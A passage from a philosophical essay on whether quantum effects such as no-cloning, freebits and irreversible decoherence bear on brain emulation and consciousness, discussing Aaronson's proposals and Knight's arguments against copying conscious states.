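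Branching caused by noise inside the head could be different. Suppose quantum noise in a patient's neurons gives her even odds of choosing tea or coffee. Afterwards, she drinks tea in some branches and coffee in others. If a computer with a pseudo-random generator replaced her brain, it would make the same choice in every branch where it started from the same state and received the same signals. The odds would look right to an outsider, but if the computer chose tea, no version of her in those branches would drink coffee. This changes which future versions of the patient exist, but not what it is like to be any of them. Her eyes and ears would soon receive different signals in different branches anyway, and engineers could add a quantum source of random numbers.

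Anyone emulating a room must also choose how the program handles quantum events. It can pick one outcome of each event and discard the rest, which gives a single history, or it can keep every amplitude and follow all the branches. A functionalist who accepts Chalmers's reasoning should probably expect the second kind of program to contain many people who have experiences.

### What a defender of emulating the surroundings must accept

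The locality argument is a problem for anyone who wants to emulate a brain's surroundings because they think experience depends on the brain's entanglement with them. It does not count against emulating the surroundings to supply the emulated brain with signals.

Someone who believes that experience depends on distant entangled systems has to accept changes in experience, including their own, that nobody could ever notice or report. Their belief is a brain state, and their brain would be in that state whether or not the dependence existed, so the belief cannot be a response to it.

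It is also hard to say where the emulation could stop. Light that left a 40-year-old's skin on a clear night in infancy may now be almost 40 light years away. If those photons matter to that person's experience, so does whatever they hit, and a dust cloud that absorbs one tonight could alter what the person is feeling on Earth. A defender who counts only nearby entanglement needs some other basis for the boundary, because the joint state does not mark off a nearby part.

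The last difficulty is whether calculating the joint state of a brain and a kitchen can substitute for actually being in that state. If it can, experience depends on organisation, and the defender must explain why that organisation should include distant events that have no effect on anything the patient thinks or says. If it cannot, emulating the kitchen would not restore what the patient lost in the surgery.

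## Whether a conscious state can be copied, and whether it must be irreversible

Anyone who wants to emulate a brain must first find out what state it is in. Quantum theory limits how much they can learn, because no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. This result, the *no-cloning theorem*, has led to claims about minds, including that no digital computer could be conscious. The theorem is not about experience, so each of these claims needs a further premise.

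### Why no machine can copy an unknown quantum state

Suppose that someone has built a perfect copier. It takes a system in any state |ψ⟩ and a blank system in the state |0⟩, and leaves both in |ψ⟩:

|ψ⟩|0⟩ → |ψ⟩|ψ⟩

It must also work for any other state |φ⟩. Let *s* be the overlap ⟨φ|ψ⟩, which is 1 for identical states and 0 for perfectly distinguishable ones. To find the overlap of two joint states, multiply the overlaps of their parts. Before copying, this gives *s* × 1 = *s*, because the blank is the same in both cases. After copying, it gives *s* × *s*. But an isolated quantum system never changes in a way that alters an overlap, so

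*s* = *s*²

and *s* must be 0 or 1. One machine can therefore copy both |0⟩ and |1⟩, but no machine can copy both |0⟩ and |+⟩. Their overlap is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the square of that is 0.5. It doesn't help if the copier's own parts end up in different states, because that could only make the second overlap smaller.

Aaronson proves the no-cloning theorem from the rule that quantum laws act on each part of a superposition separately. By this rule, a machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly must turn |+⟩ into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, which is an entangled pair rather than two copies of |+⟩.

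The theorem covers only unknown states. If you know how someone prepared a state, you can repeat the procedure. But you can't learn the procedure from a single system, because measuring *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ gives just one bit and destroys the rest of the information about *a* and *b*.

An object that nobody can copy may still do something useful. Aaronson describes research on quantum copy-protection showing that, at least in a few special cases, a physical object can respond to the outside world while hiding the information needed to predict its later responses. A brain could conceivably be such an object.

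### Copying, replacing and teleporting

The no-cloning theorem rules out storing an unknown quantum state in full in a digital computer, even if the surgeon in the thought experiment wants only one working brain. People can copy anything in a digital computer's memory, so if engineers could store the state there, they could load it into two machines and thereby clone it.

*Quantum teleportation* moves an unknown state without copying it. The sender and the receiver first share two particles in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The sender then makes a joint measurement on her half of the pair and on the particle whose state she wants to send, *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. There are four equally likely results, each of which leaves the receiver's particle in a different one of these states:

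*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, *a*|0⟩ − *b*|1⟩, *a*|1⟩ + *b*|0⟩ or *a*|1⟩ − *b*|0⟩

She sends him the two-bit result. Depending on the result, he swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, reverses a sign, does both or does nothing, which leaves his particle in the original state. The two bits carry no information about *a* and *b*, so they are useless to anyone without his particle. The measurement removes every trace of *a* and *b* from her side and uses up the shared pair.

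In Marchal's kind of teleportation, the scanner can leave the original unharmed, and someone then has to decide what to do with it. Aaronson points out that this decision doesn't arise in quantum teleportation, which necessarily destroys the original state. If your substitution level included unknown quantum states, nobody could carry out Marchal's duplications. Marchal's dovetailer would be unaffected, because it doesn't need to scan anyone.

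The theorem matters to brain replacement only if experience depends on details that nobody can read without disturbing them. The strength of a synapse and the firing of a neuron do not seem to be such details, since the surrounding tissue already carries many traces of them. If experience instead depends on the exact quantum state of every particle in the brain, no scan will be good enough.

The practical obstacles to scanning are so large that one commenter thought citing the theorem was overkill. Aaronson replies that people can answer any practical obstacle by imagining better technology, such as swarms of tiny scanning robots. Only a law of physics would rule out such answers, and he knows of no law outside quantum mechanics that clearly would.

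### The clean digital abstraction layer

Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk from 2014, offers a way to ask whether a brain contains unreadable details that matter. He asks whether it has a *clean digital abstraction layer*, a large-scale description that meets these conditions:

- An outside observer could obtain it, in principle, without destroying the system.
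- Anyone who also knew the system's surroundings could use it to predict very accurately what the system will do.
- Quantum uncertainty enters the prediction, if at all, only as random noise with known statistics.

A Geiger counter, which clicks when it detects radiation, has such a layer. If you build a second counter to the same design and point both at identical sources, they will click at different moments, but the clicks will follow the same statistics, which physicists can calculate. The second counter would still count as a good copy, because the quantum randomness is in the radiation rather than in the counter. An ordinary computer also has a clean layer, even if it includes a quantum source of random numbers. By measuring the voltages in its transistors, you could build a second machine that behaves in the same way.

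Aaronson regards it as an open question whether an animal brain has a clean digital abstraction layer. Perhaps robots will someday copy people's brains and predict what they do, apart from small differences due to quantum chance, and then most people would agree that brains have such a layer. But accurate prediction might also require the internal states of neurons or the configuration of their sodium channels, and physics might make it impossible to measure these without destroying the brain. If the brain has a clean layer, the molecular jostling inside neurons affects that layer only as random noise. Neuroscientists often treat the jostling this way, but nobody has shown that doing so is accurate enough to predict a particular person's behavior.

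Showing that brains have a clean layer would be easier than showing that they lack one, because a single successful copy would be enough, whereas people could blame any failure on poor technology. Even if brains lacked a clean layer, this would mean only that engineers could not accurately copy a particular person's brain. The computer they built might behave like someone else and still have experiences.

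### Digital doubles and freebits

Aaronson's interest in copying began with prediction. In his 2013 essay, he argues that no test could distinguish a machine that perfectly predicts what you do from a second copy of you. If both respond to every situation just as you would, it is hard to say why only one of them is really you, and physics alone does not seem to answer such questions.

One of his examples, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts with you asleep in a white room. An experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she simply wakes you. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes them in a thousand identical white rooms. When you wake in a white room, how likely is it that the coin landed heads? Many people say ½. Now suppose that after heads, 999 of the rooms are blue and only one is white. If ½ was right before, you should now reason that heads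 gave you only a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing white, while tails made it certain. The probability of heads is then

(½ × 1/1,000) ÷ (½ × 1/1,000 + ½) = 1/1,001

Many people find this as hard to accept as the rival answer to the first question, that heads is a thousand times more likely than tails. If nobody could copy a mind, the puzzle would never arise in practice. Aaronson thinks this is a good reason to find out whether minds can be copied, but not evidence that they can't, since nature need not suit human preferences.

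He proposes *freebits* to explain how a brain might be unpredictable without breaking any known law. A freebit is a two-state quantum system whose measurement outcomes have odds that nobody can state, even with the most complete description that physics allows. A radioactive atom is not a freebit, because physicists can calculate exactly how likely it is to decay in the next hour. The uncertainty about a freebit goes back to the initial state of the universe, for which no known law gives the odds.

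Most sources of quantum uncertainty do not qualify as freebits. Suppose that a beam of photons has a slight bias in its polarisation, and that the bias drifts for no known reason. Freebits might be responsible. But if the photons come from a laser in the next room, an observer can measure the laser and predict the drift, whatever caused the laser to behave that way. A freebit must reach the present without passing through any large object that someone could have measured on the way. It must also be a quantum system, because an observer could read an ordinary bit, whereas the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state.

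If freebits sometimes tip a neuron into firing, engineers cannot give a replacement the same odds of each response as the original brain, because nobody can say what those odds are. They could still build a replacement that behaved like a person, and the freebit picture alone doesn't imply that the replacement would lack experience. Aaronson claims only that the picture is coherent and that evidence could refute it, not that it is true. Evidence that brains are as predictable as computers with random-number generators would refute it.

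### The proposal that experience must be irreversible

In the 2014 talk, Aaronson goes further and suggests that any conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into stable, large-scale records, and that this must be an intrinsic part of how it works.

Aaronson presents the idea as speculation, in a talk he introduces as entertainment. He says he does not know whether the view is correct and admits he has no convincing argument for it from first principles. He recommends it because it would solve many puzzles at once. He proposes irreversible decoherence only as a *necessary* condition for consciousness. Stars and asteroids produce it all the time, and he does not suggest that they have experiences. A conscious system would also have to perform the right kind of computation, and perhaps do other things that nobody has identified. The idea does not require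 the brain to be a quantum computer, and Aaronson doubts that it is one.

Aaronson argues that an ordinary digital replacement would not meet the condition, even though every warm chip produces decoherence that nobody can undo. In a computer, the heat is separate from the information processing. The voltages that determine what the machine does next don't depend on the microscopic details that the heat carries away, except in known ways if the computer has a quantum random-number generator. If this view is right, the surgeon's patient would have no experience. Her replacement would have a better chance of having experience if small physical accidents affected its components as much as they affect neurons, and if nobody could model it accurately without taking it apart. Engineers could not mass-produce identical copies of such a machine.

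This reply shows that an ordinary computer is already irreversible but doesn't depend on details that nobody can read. The condition therefore counts against the patient's computer precisely because people could copy it. A functionalist can ask why being copyable should affect what the computer feels. If experience requires the unreadable details, the switch in Chalmers's dancing qualia argument might change or remove some of your experience without making you any more likely to say so.

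The condition applies more directly to a brain emulated on a quantum computer that can run backwards. The machine performs a sequence of steps *U*, which includes your thinking about breakfast, and then the reverse sequence *U*⁻¹, which restores the starting state exactly. You might have had the thoughts once, twice (the second time in reverse), or not at all, since the two sequences together have no net effect. On Aaronson's proposal, you never had them, because the machine can reverse its steps only if it keeps the emulation free of decoherence, so nothing irreversible happens in it. The proposal would also deal with the artificial mind in the theorem that Jones and Müller discuss. If an experimenter can run that mind backwards, it is not conscious, and nobody has to treat its thoughts as real.

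An encrypted emulation on an ordinary computer would fail, as an unencrypted one would, because the computer has a clean layer. Engineers might redesign the hardware so that it amplified microscopic fluctuations, but Aaronson points out that nobody can assume those fluctuations would be encrypted too. They would leak information about what the emulation was doing. If he is right, there may be no emulation that is both conscious and fully encrypted, and Taylor's puzzle about the distant key would not arise.

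The strangest case is a brain that someone questions while hardly running it. The method comes from a thought experiment about finding out whether a package contains a bomb that explodes if anyone looks inside. A quantum computer starts in a superposition that is almost entirely "don't look", with a small amplitude ε for "look". If there is no bomb, each repetition adds another ε to the amplitude for looking, so after about 1/ε repetitions the computer is very likely to be in the "look" state. If there is a bomb, it prevents this build-up, and each repetition has only a probability of ε² of setting it off. The total risk is

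(1/ε) × ε² = ε

With ε = 0.001, a thousand repetitions reveal the bomb with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion. An emulation of your brain that answers a yes-or-no question could take the bomb's place. If your answer is yes, the experimenter can learn it even though the total probability that the emulation ever ran is only ε. It is hard to say whether you were conscious throughout the procedure or only in the tiny part of the superposition where the emulation ran. Aaronson's condition implies that you were not conscious at all, because the method works only if the emulation stays coherent.

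### What an unconscious emulation would say about itself

A reader of the talk objected that an accurate emulation of someone interested in consciousness would insist that it was conscious. If the emulation was wrong, its reasons for insisting would have nothing to do with whether it was conscious. Shanahan raised the same problem for integrated information theory with his Twin Tononi thought experiment.

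Aaronson replies that a simple chatbot can also claim to be conscious, and nobody takes this as evidence about consciousness in general. People can expose the chatbot by asking it silly questions. An accurate emulation would pass any such test, but someone could run a second copy of its code, watch the copy give the same answers, and trace how it produced them. This would show that the emulation was copyable and predictable, but only someone who already accepted the condition would conclude that it was unconscious.

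Another commenter defended Aaronson with an analogy. A smoke machine that reproduces the smoke of a burning building will bring the fire brigade, but fire still helps produce the smoke when a building really burns. Similarly, experience might cause your reports about experience even if something else causes the emulation's. The analogy is fair, but fire and smoke machines produce smoke by different processes. An emulation at the right level reproduces the process that leads to your reports, so a defender would have to identify a role for experience in that process that the emulation leaves out.

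### Stray photons, mirrors and closed universes

The condition requires that nobody could reverse what a conscious system does, even in principle, and readers of the talk looked for cases where this gave absurd results. One described a large quantum computer that keeps everything reversible until a single photon escapes into space, and objected that one photon surely could not make it conscious. Aaronson agrees, because he never said that irreversibility was sufficient for consciousness, and because one photon carries away only a few qubits of information, which would make no difference in any reasonable version of the view.

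The same reader then suggested letting enough photons escape to satisfy the condition, but placing a mirror in their path. A radioactive atom sets the mirror, with even odds, either to send the photons back, which keeps everything reversible, or to let them go. Aaronson was asked whether the computer would then be conscious half the time, and he called this the hardest question anyone had asked. He answered that the computer is probably never conscious, because the fact that someone could have reversed it is evidence against consciousness even if nobody does.

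He accepts that if aliens could enclose the Earth so that nothing ever escaped, without interfering with anyone's brain, then by this condition nobody on Earth would ever have been conscious, even if the aliens never came. Since people are conscious, he would then conclude that the condition was wrong. But he doubts that aliens could do it, because any real mirror would leak or disintegrate long before the light had restored the original state.

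If perfect mirrors had surrounded the solar system at a distance of one light year since before you were born, you would breathe, think and complain of toothache as you do now, but light that left your skin today would return in two years. By Aaronson's condition, you might then have no experience. Such dependence on distant things would be undetectable, according to the locality argument. Aaronson admits that someone might have to look billions of years ahead to be sure that a process was irreversible. He thinks this is tolerable because no ordinary question in physics depends on which systems are conscious, so the distant future would not influence present events. That resolves the worry about physics, but your belief that your tooth hurts would still not depend on whether you felt anything.

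The problem arises more generally in a closed universe. In what physicists call *anti-de Sitter space*, the boundary reflects whatever reaches it, so everything that escapes eventually comes back and all decoherence can in principle undo itself. Aaronson responds that our universe does not appear to be like this. Since 1998, astronomers have had evidence that its expansion is accelerating, and most of the light now leaving the Earth will pass beyond a horizon from which nobody could ever retrieve it. If cosmologists turned out to be wrong, he would give up the proposal and look for another rather than conclude that nobody had ever been conscious.

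Several people who heard Aaronson's talk told him they would accept a relative version of his view. If aliens outside our universe were running it as a simulation, they could copy and rewind us, so they should not regard us as conscious. We could do neither to one another, so we should regard one another as conscious. Aaronson says he is happy with this version. He also suggests that which systems are conscious may be closer to a question about what people should value than to a question of fact. A relative view may suit someone deciding which machines it is acceptable to destroy, but it doesn't suit felt experience such as a toothache, because whether your tooth hurts does not depend on the observer.

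In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 talk replying to Penrose, Aaronson combines the condition with the freebit picture. He suggests that, to be conscious, something would have to keep amplifying microscopic details that nothing has measured or recorded since the very early universe. This would also exclude *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance from drifting particles in the distant future, because they would lack the right connection to the early universe. He likes the view's moral consequences. Murder destroys something that nobody can restore, whereas deleting five of ten copies of an AI program would be at most a lesser offence. The view also suggests that deleting the last copy might not be murder, since there may be nothing it is like to be the program, but he says he would play it safe and keep it.

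### Knight's argument from unique histories

Andrew Knight claims to prove what Aaronson only suggests. Knight (2019), in *Killing Science Fiction*, argues that nobody can copy or repeat a conscious state:

1. A conscious state depends entirely on some underlying physical state.
2. A quantum measurement creates a lasting correlation, so a physical state contains traces of every measurement in its past.
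3. Two physical states that follow different measurement results can therefore never develop into the same state.
4. The same is true of conscious states, so each conscious state has only one possible history.
5. A copy would not have that history, so it would not be in the same conscious state.

In one of Knight's examples, a random quantum error in a tax office's computer determines whether a man receives a cheque for $1,000 or a demand for the same amount. He might drive to the bank with the cheque and have an accident, or kick a hole in a wall over the demand and find gold behind it. Knight finds it inconceivable that these two lives could lead to exactly the same experience. He allows a possible exception for histories lasting only a second or so, because conscious states may lag behind the physical changes that produce them.

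The argument relies on the claim that states carry their whole history with them. This is plausible for a complete isolated system, but not for a part of one. Setting a bit in a computer to 0 leaves it in the same state whether it was 0 or 1 before. The difference between those two histories survives only in the surroundings, for instance in the heat the computer gives off. Two brains could likewise reach the same reduced state through different histories, with the evidence of the difference somewhere else.

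Even if every brain state had a unique history, step 4 would not follow. Knight accepts that many physical states can produce the same conscious state, so two physical states with different histories might produce the same one. Suppose you see either an A or a B flash on a screen and immediately forget which. Your experience a minute later might be the same in both cases. Knight replies that your later experiences will eventually reveal which letter you saw, so the two conscious states cannot be the same. But your experiences in the two cases could differ later without differing now. Knight also concedes that he has not shown that a loss of correlation in conscious states would violate physics.

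Knight concludes that computers cannot be conscious, because anyone can run the same software again, whatever happened before. But by step 2, a running computer is a physical system with its own history, like a brain. Each run of the program would therefore meet a requirement that every conscious state have a unique history. The argument would at most show that no two runs produce the same conscious state. Every run could still produce some experience.

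Knight also claims that experience depends on entanglement with things far beyond the brain. When a carpenter watches a digger level a building site, he says, the experience requires that someone really moved several tons of soil and that the world still contains evidence of it. A functionalist can give Block's answer that the soil causes the experience but is not part of it, and can add that entanglement with the soil carries no further signals to the carpenter's brain.

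### Knight's argument from relativity

Knight's later argument does not rely on history. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) presents it with two assumptions and treats identity as part of what a conscious state is. Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, separates out identity, which makes the argument easier to assess. He argues that these assumptions contradict one another:

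- *Supervenience*: some physical state is enough to produce a particular conscious state of a person.
- *Identity*: if that physical state develops into another that produces a conscious state, the later conscious state belongs to the same person.
- *Copiability*: someone can produce the same physical state elsewhere without preventing other copies from developing.

Suppose that engineers scan Alice, destroy the original, and create two copies of her in empty space. The copies are so far apart that no signal can pass between them during the experiment. They face in opposite directions, so when they open their eyes they see different stars. If only one copy existed, it would be Alice and she would see its stars. With two copies, there are three possibilities:

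1. She sees neither view. But each copy would have been enough to produce Alice by itself, and neither can affect the other.
2. She sees both. But what one copy experiences cannot depend on light reaching the other.
3. She sees only one. But nothing could select which. Nature could not choose the copy that woke first, because in special relativity observers in relative motion could disagree about which one that was.

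Waking the copies at different times does not help. If the second copy woke years after the first, whether Alice had the first copy's experience might depend on whether someone later created the second copy.

The contradiction depends on Identity, which makes both copies the same person. A functionalist can say that there are now two people, who share Alice's memories but are looking at different stars. Both have experiences, and neither has to see both views. Knight grants that someone who gives up Identity avoids the contradiction, and he allows that a computer might have a kind of consciousness without lasting identity. He also acknowledges that relativity is not essential, because the same problem arises whenever the two copies develop independently.

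Knight defends Identity partly by arguing that science depends on it, since a scientist must expect to be the same person when she reads the result as when she set up the experiment. He also points out that everyone seems to believe in it. If a travel agent offered you a week in Tahiti for $10,000, or $6,000 to send an exact copy of you while you lay anaesthetised at home, you would want to know whether *you* would enjoy the cheaper holiday before choosing it. These points support a belief in ordinary survival, in which one person at breakfast becomes one person at lunch. They don't show what happens when one person becomes two, because no one has had to deal with that.

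The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases of divided brains to argue that identity can break down in this way. Knight objects that these cases depend on copying conscious states, which he denies is possible. The objection would be fair against someone who used Parfit's cases to prove that Identity is false. But a functionalist only needs to point out that Knight's three assumptions cannot all be true, and that his argument does not show which one to reject.

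Knight also replies that if there is no lasting identity, no copy could be *him*, so uploading him to a computer is still impossible. This conclusion is about survival and leaves open whether the computer would have the same kind of experience as he does.

Someone who wants to allow for survival could say that Alice survives if there is exactly one copy of her but not if there are two. Each copy's identity would then depend on whether the other existed. This could be true even though no signal could pass between them, just as Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died without needing to receive a signal. A second copy could change whether the first counts as Alice without changing anything the first sees or feels.
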